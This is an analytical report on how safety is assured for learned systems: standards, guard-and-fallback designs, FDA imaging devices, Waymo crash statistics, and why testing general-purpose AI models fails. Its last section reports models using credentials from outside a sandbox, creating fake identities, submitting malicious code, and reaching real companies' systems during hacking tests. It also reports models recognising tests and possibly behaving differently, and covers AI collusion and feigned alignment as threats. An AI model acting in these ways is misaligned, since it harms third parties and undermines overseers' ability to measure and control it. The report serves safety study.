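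IEC's draft of the third edition applies directly to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with the extra requirements in TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, but it allows safety integrity levels (SILs) to apply to the hardware that runs such software. A manufacturer might therefore offer a chip suitable for SIL 3 functions without showing anything about the model a customer runs on it.

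TS 22440 appears to be behind the third edition. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, while voting on the final text of IEC's part 1 ended in November. If the third edition comes out first, developers of class II systems will have to wait for the TS 22440 requirements it refers to.

### Three cases

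**A camera that stops the robot.** This is level A1, because the robot brakes without asking anyone. Class II seems reasonable inside a warehouse, where the owner controls the lighting and knows who works there. Each test picture also has a clear right answer, since it either shows a person or does not. ISO/IEC suggests checking four things:

- whether the data cover every danger in the hazard analysis
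- whether they include all reasonable variations of each one
- whether there are enough varied examples of each
- whether the model's answers stay the same under small changes that a human would ignore

Developers might be unable to show this for a public street, where there may be prams, fancy dress and snow. The same model would then be class III.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the example of a predictive maintenance model that warns of generator failures 30 days ahead. If the model is wrong, the owner may replace parts too early. The model could be level D if no safety function depends on the generator.

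A model that predicts wear in the feed valve from the earlier reactor example is level C. The valve's probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0044 is based on yearly tests. If the model predicts little wear and the owner tests the valve only every two years as a result, the pfd doubles to about 0.0088, which is more than the 0.0083 allowed for the whole high-pressure trip. Developers can compare the model's predictions with the condition of real valves, so class II is plausible. A simpler safeguard is to use the predictions to bring tests forward but never to postpone them.

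**A language model that advises a plant operator** cannot move a valve, but its bad advice can still lead the operator to raise the pressure, so it is at least level C. If that happens once every two years at the same reactor, and the relief valve fails once in 100 demands, it adds 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 bursts a year to the previous 0.0012, for a total of 0.0062 before counting the trip. To keep to one burst in 100,000 years, the trip would need a pfd of about 0.0016. Its hardware alone has a pfd of 0.0046, so the owner would have to redesign it.

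If the owner also counts the operator's response to alarms as a layer of protection, and the operator relies on the model's advice, that advice becomes part of the safety system, at level A2. The model looks like class III in either role, because an operator can ask it anything and nobody can list the right answers in advance. Its advice reaches the plant through the operator, so running the model on a separate computer does not make it level D. Using the model to draft purchase orders for office supplies would be level D.

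### Putting a guard around the learned part

Developers can often avoid relying on a learned component for safety. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, distinguish making an AI system safe from using it safely. In their example, a car uses AI for smooth cruise control, while radar and simple rules prevent collisions. The warehouse robot can work the same way if a learned controller chooses its speed and route, and a guard handles emergencies:

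1. The learned controller sends commands to the motors.
2. The guard measures the robot's speed from its wheels and the distance to the nearest object with a laser scanner.
3. It calculates how much room the robot needs to stop. If an object is closer than that, the guard disconnects the learned controller.
4. A simple fallback takes over, which here applies the brakes until the robot stands still.

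The required distance must include how far the robot and any approaching person move before the robot stops, plus the scanner's error. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres a second, the scanner and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and braking then slows it by 2 metres a second every second. The robot therefore needs 1.3 seconds to stop. Somebody may be walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second during that time, and the scanner may be wrong by 0.1 metres.

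| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, before the brakes respond | 2 × 0.3 | 0.6 m |
| Robot, while braking | 2² / (2 × 2) | 1.0 m |
| Person walking | 1.6 × 1.3 | 2.1 m |
| Scanner error | | 0.1 m |
| Total | | 3.8 m |

Leaving out the response time would give 2.7 metres, which is over a metre too short. At half the speed, the robot needs only 1.9 metres. The learned controller can therefore still work near people if the robot slows down first.

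This guard monitors the robot's state, not its individual commands. Limits on commands tend to be stricter than necessary, and ISO/IEC warns that a tightly limited model may behave like the limiter. A guard can also check for inputs unlike the training data, but simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to find the gaps in that data. A second learned model could do this, but such models sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence.

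When safety depends on this arrangement, Winther and Fredriksen require evidence for three claims:

- The guard detects the problem and switches in time.
- The fallback can keep the system safe from the moment it takes over. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot would need 6.4 metres instead of 3.8.
- Neither the learned controller nor the guard can disable the fallback. If they all share one computer, for example, the learned controller might use so much processing time that the brakes respond late.

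None of this requires evidence about how the learned controller works. Winther and Fredriksen conclude that its mistakes will often cause needless stops, which make the system less reliable but not dangerous. Frequent stops can still affect safety, though, because each one depends on the guard working. If the guard fails once in 10,000 demands, it will fail about every 27 years at one demand a day, but about every 14 months at one demand an hour.

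Winther and Fredriksen argue that the controller may keep learning in service, because the guard treats it as a black box. ISO/IEC's scheme would not allow this for the robot, whose controller is level C because it affects how often the guard has to act. This restriction seems right unless somebody also monitors and limits that frequency.

Process plants may have less use for the idea. Myklebust and colleagues adapt the guard to a plant's shutdown system, with a backup that does little more than bring the plant to a safe state. They expect AI in such shutdown functions only in rare cases, and suggest using it first for time-consuming tasks such as classifying equipment failures. DNV's *State of the art for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise puts predictive maintenance and optimisation first for the petroleum industry, and expects AI in control functions, including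 drilling, only in the longer term.

### When a guard does not work

A guard can act only on dangers it can sense. A laser that sweeps a flat plane just above the floor will miss a load hanging from a shelf at head height. The designer can add another sensor, but only for dangers somebody has thought of.

Engineers also need a boundary that they can write down. Limits on distance or pressure are easy to write, but no simple rule can determine whether a model has missed a tumour in a scan. A guard that could check this would have to interpret the scan as well as the model does, so its developers would face the original problem again. Advice from a language model is hard to check for the same reason. A guard can block any command to raise the pressure above 9 bar, but it can't detect every misleading explanation of an alarm.

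The fallback may itself be dangerous. A warehouse robot can simply stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a patient may die if a ventilator stops. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted its controls. Ladkin explains that one aim was to let pilots fly normally after the aircraft had lost some control surfaces. Switching back to the conventional controller would then leave a damaged aircraft under the control of a program designed for an undamaged one.

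Ladkin uses this aircraft to criticise TR 5469. He says the document treats AI as a store of knowledge that another program consults, whereas the aircraft's network helped to command the controls directly. His objection applies to the document's general description of AI, but its advice on guards does cover controllers of moving systems, including how to switch control before momentum carries the system into danger.

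A human is not always a good fallback either. Ladkin notes at least two fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver did not react. Human intervention can also make things worse. In ISO/IEC's example, a driver who has not noticed black ice takes over because the car seems to be driving too carefully.

Even a suitable guard gives no protection if somebody disconnects it. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had detected her but kept changing its classification of her over the last five seconds. According to Ladkin, the automatic braking system fitted by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had been switched off in favour of Uber's own, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. This account does not establish that Volvo's system would have saved her.

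### Advice to the owners of critical infrastructure

In December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as power grids and water treatment plants. CISA wrote it with the FBI, the National Security Agency, Australia's cybersecurity centre and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

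The agencies say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They argue that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information, which would mislead operators. They do not give a failure rate. The argument would be weaker for models that invent less, but those models would still lack a specification to check them against.

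The guidance does not oppose other uses. It describes predictive models as typically running close to the equipment and language models as typically running in business systems, possibly on data exported from the plant. It recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to that network. It also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. These thresholds serve much the same purpose as the robot's switching rule.

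CISA and its partners warn that human supervision can fail too, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant without it. Operators may also learn to ignore alarms if most of them are false. Suppose a dangerous fault is present on one shift in 1,000, and a model detects 99% of such faults but raises a false alarm on 1% of normal shifts. In 1,000 shifts, the operators will see about ten false alarms and one real one. The agencies therefore advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur.

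The guidance is voluntary. It warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that current international AI standards mostly address ordinary information technology.

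## When is statistical evidence accepted for a learned system?

Regulators already let some learned systems make decisions that people's lives depend on, largely because of measured results. The best-documented examples are programs that read medical images and driverless cars that carry passengers. They are the strongest counterexamples to the view that probabilistic evidence is never enough in safety-critical work.

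### Programs that read scans

The FDA clears most AI-enabled devices through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. Manufacturers commonly develop the software under the standard IEC 62304, but nobody can trace a trained model's answers to written requirements. For a program that reads medical images, the main evidence is usually a count of its right and wrong answers on patients whom doctors have diagnosed by other means.

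In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the picture. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, the program caught 87% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared about 90% of those without it (its specificity). About 200 patients had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from roughly 82% to 91%. A few hundred patients are enough to estimate accuracy at this level, but testing can't feasibly show that a system meets a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

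Many devices have weaker evidence behind them. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* examined 950 FDA-authorised, AI-enabled devices and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and many of the recalled devices had reached the market without reported clinical validation. A recall can be as minor as a software correction, but the timing suggests that some of these faults could have been found before release.

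The best evidence so far comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read those with the highest. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings.

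| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI, and in interim results the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower. But most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The rest of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused any trouble. The 12% fall in interval cancers could also be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. That range still excludes a 20% increase, which was what the trial mainly set out to rule out.

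The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also did not test the program alone, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The result may not hold for other patients. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how imaging systems trained at a university hospital often do worse at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as veterans or people from rural areas. Training tends to improve accuracy on common cases at the expense of rare ones. If a model catches 90% of common tumours and 60% of an unusual kind, its overall sensitivity is 88.5% where the unusual kind makes up 5% of cases and 78% where it makes up 40%.

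### Permission to change the model

A manufacturer who significantly changes a device normally has to apply to the FDA again, and this requirement discourages retraining. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA accepts certain changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's final guidance of August 2025 applies to all three routes and sets out when a change still needs a new submission. RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that an earlier version from December 2024 added a section on version control.

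A plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker of an eye-disease program might plan to retrain it every year on new photographs, and promise to release a new version only if it detects the disease in at least 87.5% of 200 patients who have it. Retraining the program to detect glaucoma as well would fall outside the plan.

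Repeated attempts increase the chance of passing the test by luck. Suppose each retrained version actually catches only 85%, which gives it nearly a one in five chance of passing. If the manufacturer tries five versions, each on a fresh set of 200 patients, there is almost a two in three chance that at least one passes. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger test.

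Monitoring after release is less settled. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their lives (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The law firm Hogan Lovells expects that developers will have to validate their models on representative populations and watch for drift (*AI as health care*). But *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the document as a draft in May 2026, and the FDA has put its completion on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda.

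### How far must a driverless car drive?

Human drivers are an obvious standard for driverless cars. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

The calculation is the one behind the 3/n bound, with miles in place of tests. For 95% confidence that the cars do no worse than the human rate, the number of miles they must drive without a death is

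n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. The bound also assumes no deaths at all, which is unrealistic over such distances, so Kalra and Paddock worked out what testers would need if failures occurred:

| What the testers want to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
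|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

Researchers have concluded that developers cannot demonstrate the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving alone before putting them on sale. In 2025, a participant in a mailing list for safety engineers objected that this argument rested on simplistic assumptions. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agreed that the assumption that the car and its use never change is normally wrong. But he defended the conclusion, because a safety claim that fails even under this favourable assumption is plainly too optimistic. His own criticism was that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone, because the developers' precautions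 before the first trip already justify some prior confidence.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has since driven far enough for its injury rate to be tested statistically. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes the number of crashes its cars had and the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard method for counts of rare events, and treat the human crash rate as known.

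| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, so the remaining doubts are about how the comparison is made. Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports that American regulators require, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records for the same counties. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and counts every crash regardless of fault. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there is one crash for every 200 miles driven, but one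 crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's rate with the first figure would make it look twice as dangerous as it is.

Some of Waymo's other choices raise the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The comparison covers all human drivers, including drunk ones, and does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo's cars sometimes have nobody inside to injure, but their airbags open anyway, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did. Waymo does not count a serious injury until it has obtained the police report. If three of the cases still awaiting reports proved serious, the reduction in serious-injury crashes would be 90%. None of these corrections comes close to removing Waymo's advantage.

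In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which Waymo lists among its research partners, separately compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own method gives 84% fewer injury crashes there. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, stresses that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

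The evidence does not yet show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than that would still have a 20% chance of one death or none, so even a record that good would not establish an improvement. The formula for failure-free driving does not apply, because Waymo's method counts crashes whoever caused them, and one of those crashes was fatal. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person died. Waymo was not to blame. The company says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately.

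That could change fairly soon. The 11 billion mile figure applies to a car only 20% safer than a human driver. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, as they cut injuries, about 580 million miles would very probably be enough to demonstrate it. Quartz (2026) puts the total at over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet is adding about 50 million every three months and at that rate would reach 580 million around the end of 2027. The result would still apply only to the kind of roads the cars already drive on, which Quartz describes as pre-mapped and urban.

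### What a new version inherits

By then, the software will have changed many times. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because each release has too few on its own. The pooled figure is a fair measure of the service's effect on road safety so far, but weaker evidence about the next release. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the same strict view as Littlewood, that tests count only for the version tested.

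Developers usually have reason to think that an updated version is better, so discarding the whole record after each update would be excessive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much weight such a belief should carry. In one example, version A needs 69 million miles without a death to meet a target. Even after A has driven those miles, and with assessors 80% confident that version B is safer, B needs about 170 million miles of its own, more than twice as many as A.

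The reason is that confidence in A came partly from the engineering behind it, whereas for B the assessors rely on a weaker belief that the update did not make the car worse. If there is a 20% chance that it did, even a perfect record for A could justify no more than 80% confidence in B. If the assessors are 99% confident that it did not, A's record can be long enough for B to need no further miles. A developer therefore gains more from strong evidence about the update itself, such as replaying old incidents in simulation, than from a longer record for A. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a car that moves to a new area.

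Monitoring can make up for some of this doubt, but only for common failures. At its present pace, Waymo has two or three injury crashes a week. If an update doubled that rate, the company would probably notice within a month. Serious-injury crashes are much rarer, at three in 271 million miles, so a doubling of their rate would take nearly five years to detect with the same confidence.

### Putting the number inside an argument

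Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, using tests against set criteria and a safety case. It uses its crash record only afterwards, to check that this process works. This fits Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, since the first driverless cars carried passengers before anyone could have had the statistics to show they were safe.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around such a case. The National Academies describe it as requiring evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. For a driverless car, a crash rate is one piece of evidence, and the developer also has to defend the assumptions that connect it to the next release:

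| Assumption behind the crash rate | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The comparison with human drivers is fair | Results under different benchmarks and corrections |
| The new version is no worse | Simulated replays, tests on closed tracks |
| The new area resembles the old ones | Data on its weather, roads and traffic |
| The company will notice if safety declines | Alarm thresholds, with authority to withdraw cars |

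The standard does not specify how large the numbers must be. Braband and Schäbe examined a draft in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and complain that it covers what developers should argue but not how to argue it. According to the draft's preface, conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is more specific about the learned parts of road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the model from those for the whole vehicle. An assurance argument then combines these requirements with evidence about the training data, the tests and the monitoring in service. The document sets no general maximum error rate, so a measured error rate counts as evidence only when compared with a requirement that the developers have justified. For example, they might show that a car takes enough camera images per second to tolerate missing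 a pedestrian in one image, but not in ten in a row. The error rate for single images would then be weak evidence that the model meets this requirement, because a model that misses a pedestrian once may well miss the same person in the next nine images.

Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, propose treating a model's mistakes like random hardware failures. Suppose a safety function may fail on at most ten in 1,000 demands, and hardware failures account for four of those. The model could then be wrong on at most six. Engineers can use this limit only for a fixed operational profile, because the model's mistakes are still systematic failures.

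### Does the pattern explain the refusals?

The cases where statistics succeed have a good deal in common. People already do the job, and somebody has measured how well. The target is moderate, the task has limits, and one mistake harms one patient or the people in one crash. Comparing some of the systems in earlier sections shows how far these conditions explain what regulators accept:

| System | Measured human baseline | Target that tests can reach | Bounded task | Harm limited to one patient or crash | Statistics are central evidence |
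|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported mammography | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless taxi | Yes | For injuries | Yes | Mostly | Yes, after release |
| Aircraft flight controls | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Language model advising a plant | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Program for a reactor trip | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Infusion pump software | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

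Airlines and pump makers also monitor after release, so monitoring does not distinguish the two groups. Monitoring matters most where the first users face uncertainty that only experience can reduce.

Robotaxi failures are mostly separate events, but one mistake can affect Waymo's whole fleet because all of its cars run similar software. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped in the streets at the same time. A count of separate crashes would miss that kind of failure.

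The conditions account well for flight controls and the language model, but not for the infusion pump. Since 5% of overdoses are fatal, the manufacturer's limit of one death in 100,000 infusions allows the software to cause one overdose in 5,000 infusions. About 15,000 representative infusions without a failure would support that rate at 95% confidence. A laboratory could run that many, yet many manufacturers still assume that the software will fail.

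The pump's designers can use a clamp to stop an overdose whatever the software does, and the clamp costs less than establishing how often the software fails. A program that reads mammograms has no equivalent safeguard, so the choice is between the program and a radiologist, who also misses cancers at a measured rate.

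## What can testing show about general-purpose AI models?

Waymo's cars only drive and a mammography program only reads mammograms, so researchers can count how often each gets its job wrong. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no single job. One person may ask it to explain a prescription and another to write a program. It can also work as an agent, searching the web and running commands until it finishes a task. Developers test these models heavily and publish many of the results as percentages, but most of the conditions for estimating a failure rate in use from those results do not hold.

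### A million failures within the limit

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 requests at random from those that users will send, and the model handles all of them acceptably. By the 3/n rule, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 requests. The true failure rate may be lower, but the test does not rule out a rate close to that limit, which would mean about a million failures in a billion uses. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so a popular model reaches a billion uses within hours.

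| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Most failures do little harm, and a million wrong dates in film summaries may be tolerable, but helping somebody make a weapon can do serious harm. Hardly any ordinary requests give a model the chance to provide such help, so handling ordinary requests without failure is weak evidence that it wouldn't. Developers therefore write test scenarios that give it the chance.

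The main behavioural audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model from Anthropic, ran 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios. These figures come from *Section 4a*, part of an online guide to the model's system card, the developer's report on its abilities and safety tests. If no session had contained a serious failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about one in 770 sessions. If sessions with the same scenario usually end the same way, the effective sample size is closer to 1,150 and the limit is about one in 380.

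Another test uses a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, which the testers deliberately weaken. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for a sister model, Opus 5.5, and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Unless the test was tiny, chance would not explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%, but reliably distinguishing 3.1% from 3.3% would take about 120,000 scenarios for each model.

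Such percentages are useful for comparing models on the same test. The 3.1% figure is the chance that the model oversteps when the testers have left it an opportunity to do so. The test does not measure how often real work offers such an opportunity, so these percentages are not failure rates in use.

### Which conditions fail?

Statistical testing needs inputs that match real use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that American regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because its hazards depend on where it is used. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know where it will be used. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore assign the early steps of safety engineering, from describing the environment to checking the safety requirements, to the companies that build products on the model.

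Two tests of Mythos 5 show how much the choice of scenarios matters. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, which includes deception and cooperation with misuse. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability and gave it internet access, as a real attacker would have. The model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on the code-sharing website GitHub. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later called this behaviour severe.

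Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) covers hacking tests with open internet access. Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. It would be wrong to expect the same rate when people use the model to write letters, or to expect the June result when hackers use it.

When a product uses a model for one narrow task, the test inputs can closely resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. A shop that uses a model only to sort incoming emails into five folders can test it on 3,000 of last month's emails, and an error rate of one in 1,000 may be good enough.

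Independent trials are also hard to obtain. An agent may take hundreds of steps in a run, and the whole run should count as one trial, as with an operating system. Even if the steps were independent, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each step would go wrong at least once in 39% of 500-step runs.

The program also changes. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test was an improvement, but it also shows how poorly one version's record can predict the next version's behaviour.

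Finally, testing reveals a failure only if somebody notices it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some runs with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

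Four incidents in 481 million runs is a rate of one in 120 million, but most of those runs gave the model no chance to attack anybody. All four incidents came from tests by one outside partner, which had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and then connected it to the internet by mistake. The relevant rate is how often a model attacks a real system in that situation, which can only be measured from runs with the same mistake.

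The review is also hard to check. A reviewer that finds all four known incidents might still miss others, because four out of four is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a reviewer that catches only 47% of incidents. A Claude model that reviews other Claude models may also miss the same things they do, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made mistakes in the same places.

### When a model suspects a test

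Conventional software usually cannot tell a good test from real use, but there are exceptions. In 2015, American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More official tests would not have revealed the excess emissions.

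A language model that has learned from a vast amount of text can recognise what a test looks like without anyone programming it to. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *Overview* reports that the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of its audit records. AISI and Anthropic used different tests, so these two figures do not show a trend.

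Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but classifies 96% of them as likely tests. If only the other 40 results are relevant to its behaviour in use, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/40, or 7.5%, instead of 0.3%. Running more tests of the same kind would lower this limit slowly, because only about one in 25 would produce a relevant result.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently, or too optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The sandbox figures have the same weakness. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore come from better recognition of tests.

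Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents, a model that believed what the testers told it would have mistaken a real company's computers for part of a harmless exercise.

Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic, for example by removing inconsistencies in the data that let the model recognise a test. They can also monitor the model in use. AISI describes a common arrangement in which one AI agent reads another's actions and written reasoning and stops the other agent before it does harm. This avoids the need to predict behaviour from tests, but the monitor must be able to detect harmful behaviour in advance. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make such detection possible are weakening in new models, some faster than the researchers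 expected.

### Attackers and identical copies

A failure rate also holds only if nobody is looking for the failures. Suppose one phrasing in a million makes a model give dangerous instructions. Someone who sends ten ordinary requests a day would come across it about once in 270 years. An attacker whose script tries one phrasing a second should need about 12 days, and fewer if the replies show which attempts came close. The attacker can then use the phrasing again and publish it.

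As the FDA and the industrial security standards concluded about hackers, the effort an attacker needs is a better measure here than a rate.

A published phrasing would also work on every copy of the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. A fault in that model is therefore present in every conversation with either product. A million failures in a billion uses might be spread over a year, or they might all happen within hours of someone posting the phrasing online.

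One answer is to add safeguards around the model. Fable uses separate programs, called classifiers, to detect high-risk requests about hacking or biology. When they block a request, an older Claude model answers it. Unlike the warehouse robot's guard, the classifiers have to interpret language, and the fallback is another model from the same company.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Developers also rely on several layers of training, known as alignment techniques, to make models behave as intended. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether these layers fail independently. With ten layers that each fail with a probability of 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if they fail independently, and 0.1 if they always fail together. If 5% of each layer's failures have a shared cause, as in the earlier shutdown example,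 the probability that all ten fail is 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 200.

Dung and Mai consider seven conditions that could defeat a technique:

- Safety costs more than developers are willing or able to pay.
- Models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- AI systems collude against the people supervising them.
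- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

They then judge which conditions apply to each of seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
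| AI feedback | A model rates answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker models, and their combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |
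| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

All five conditions that could defeat human feedback could also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. These three methods are the cheapest to use, and human feedback is a standard part of today's training. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition in the list defeats both. But Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in a leading model.

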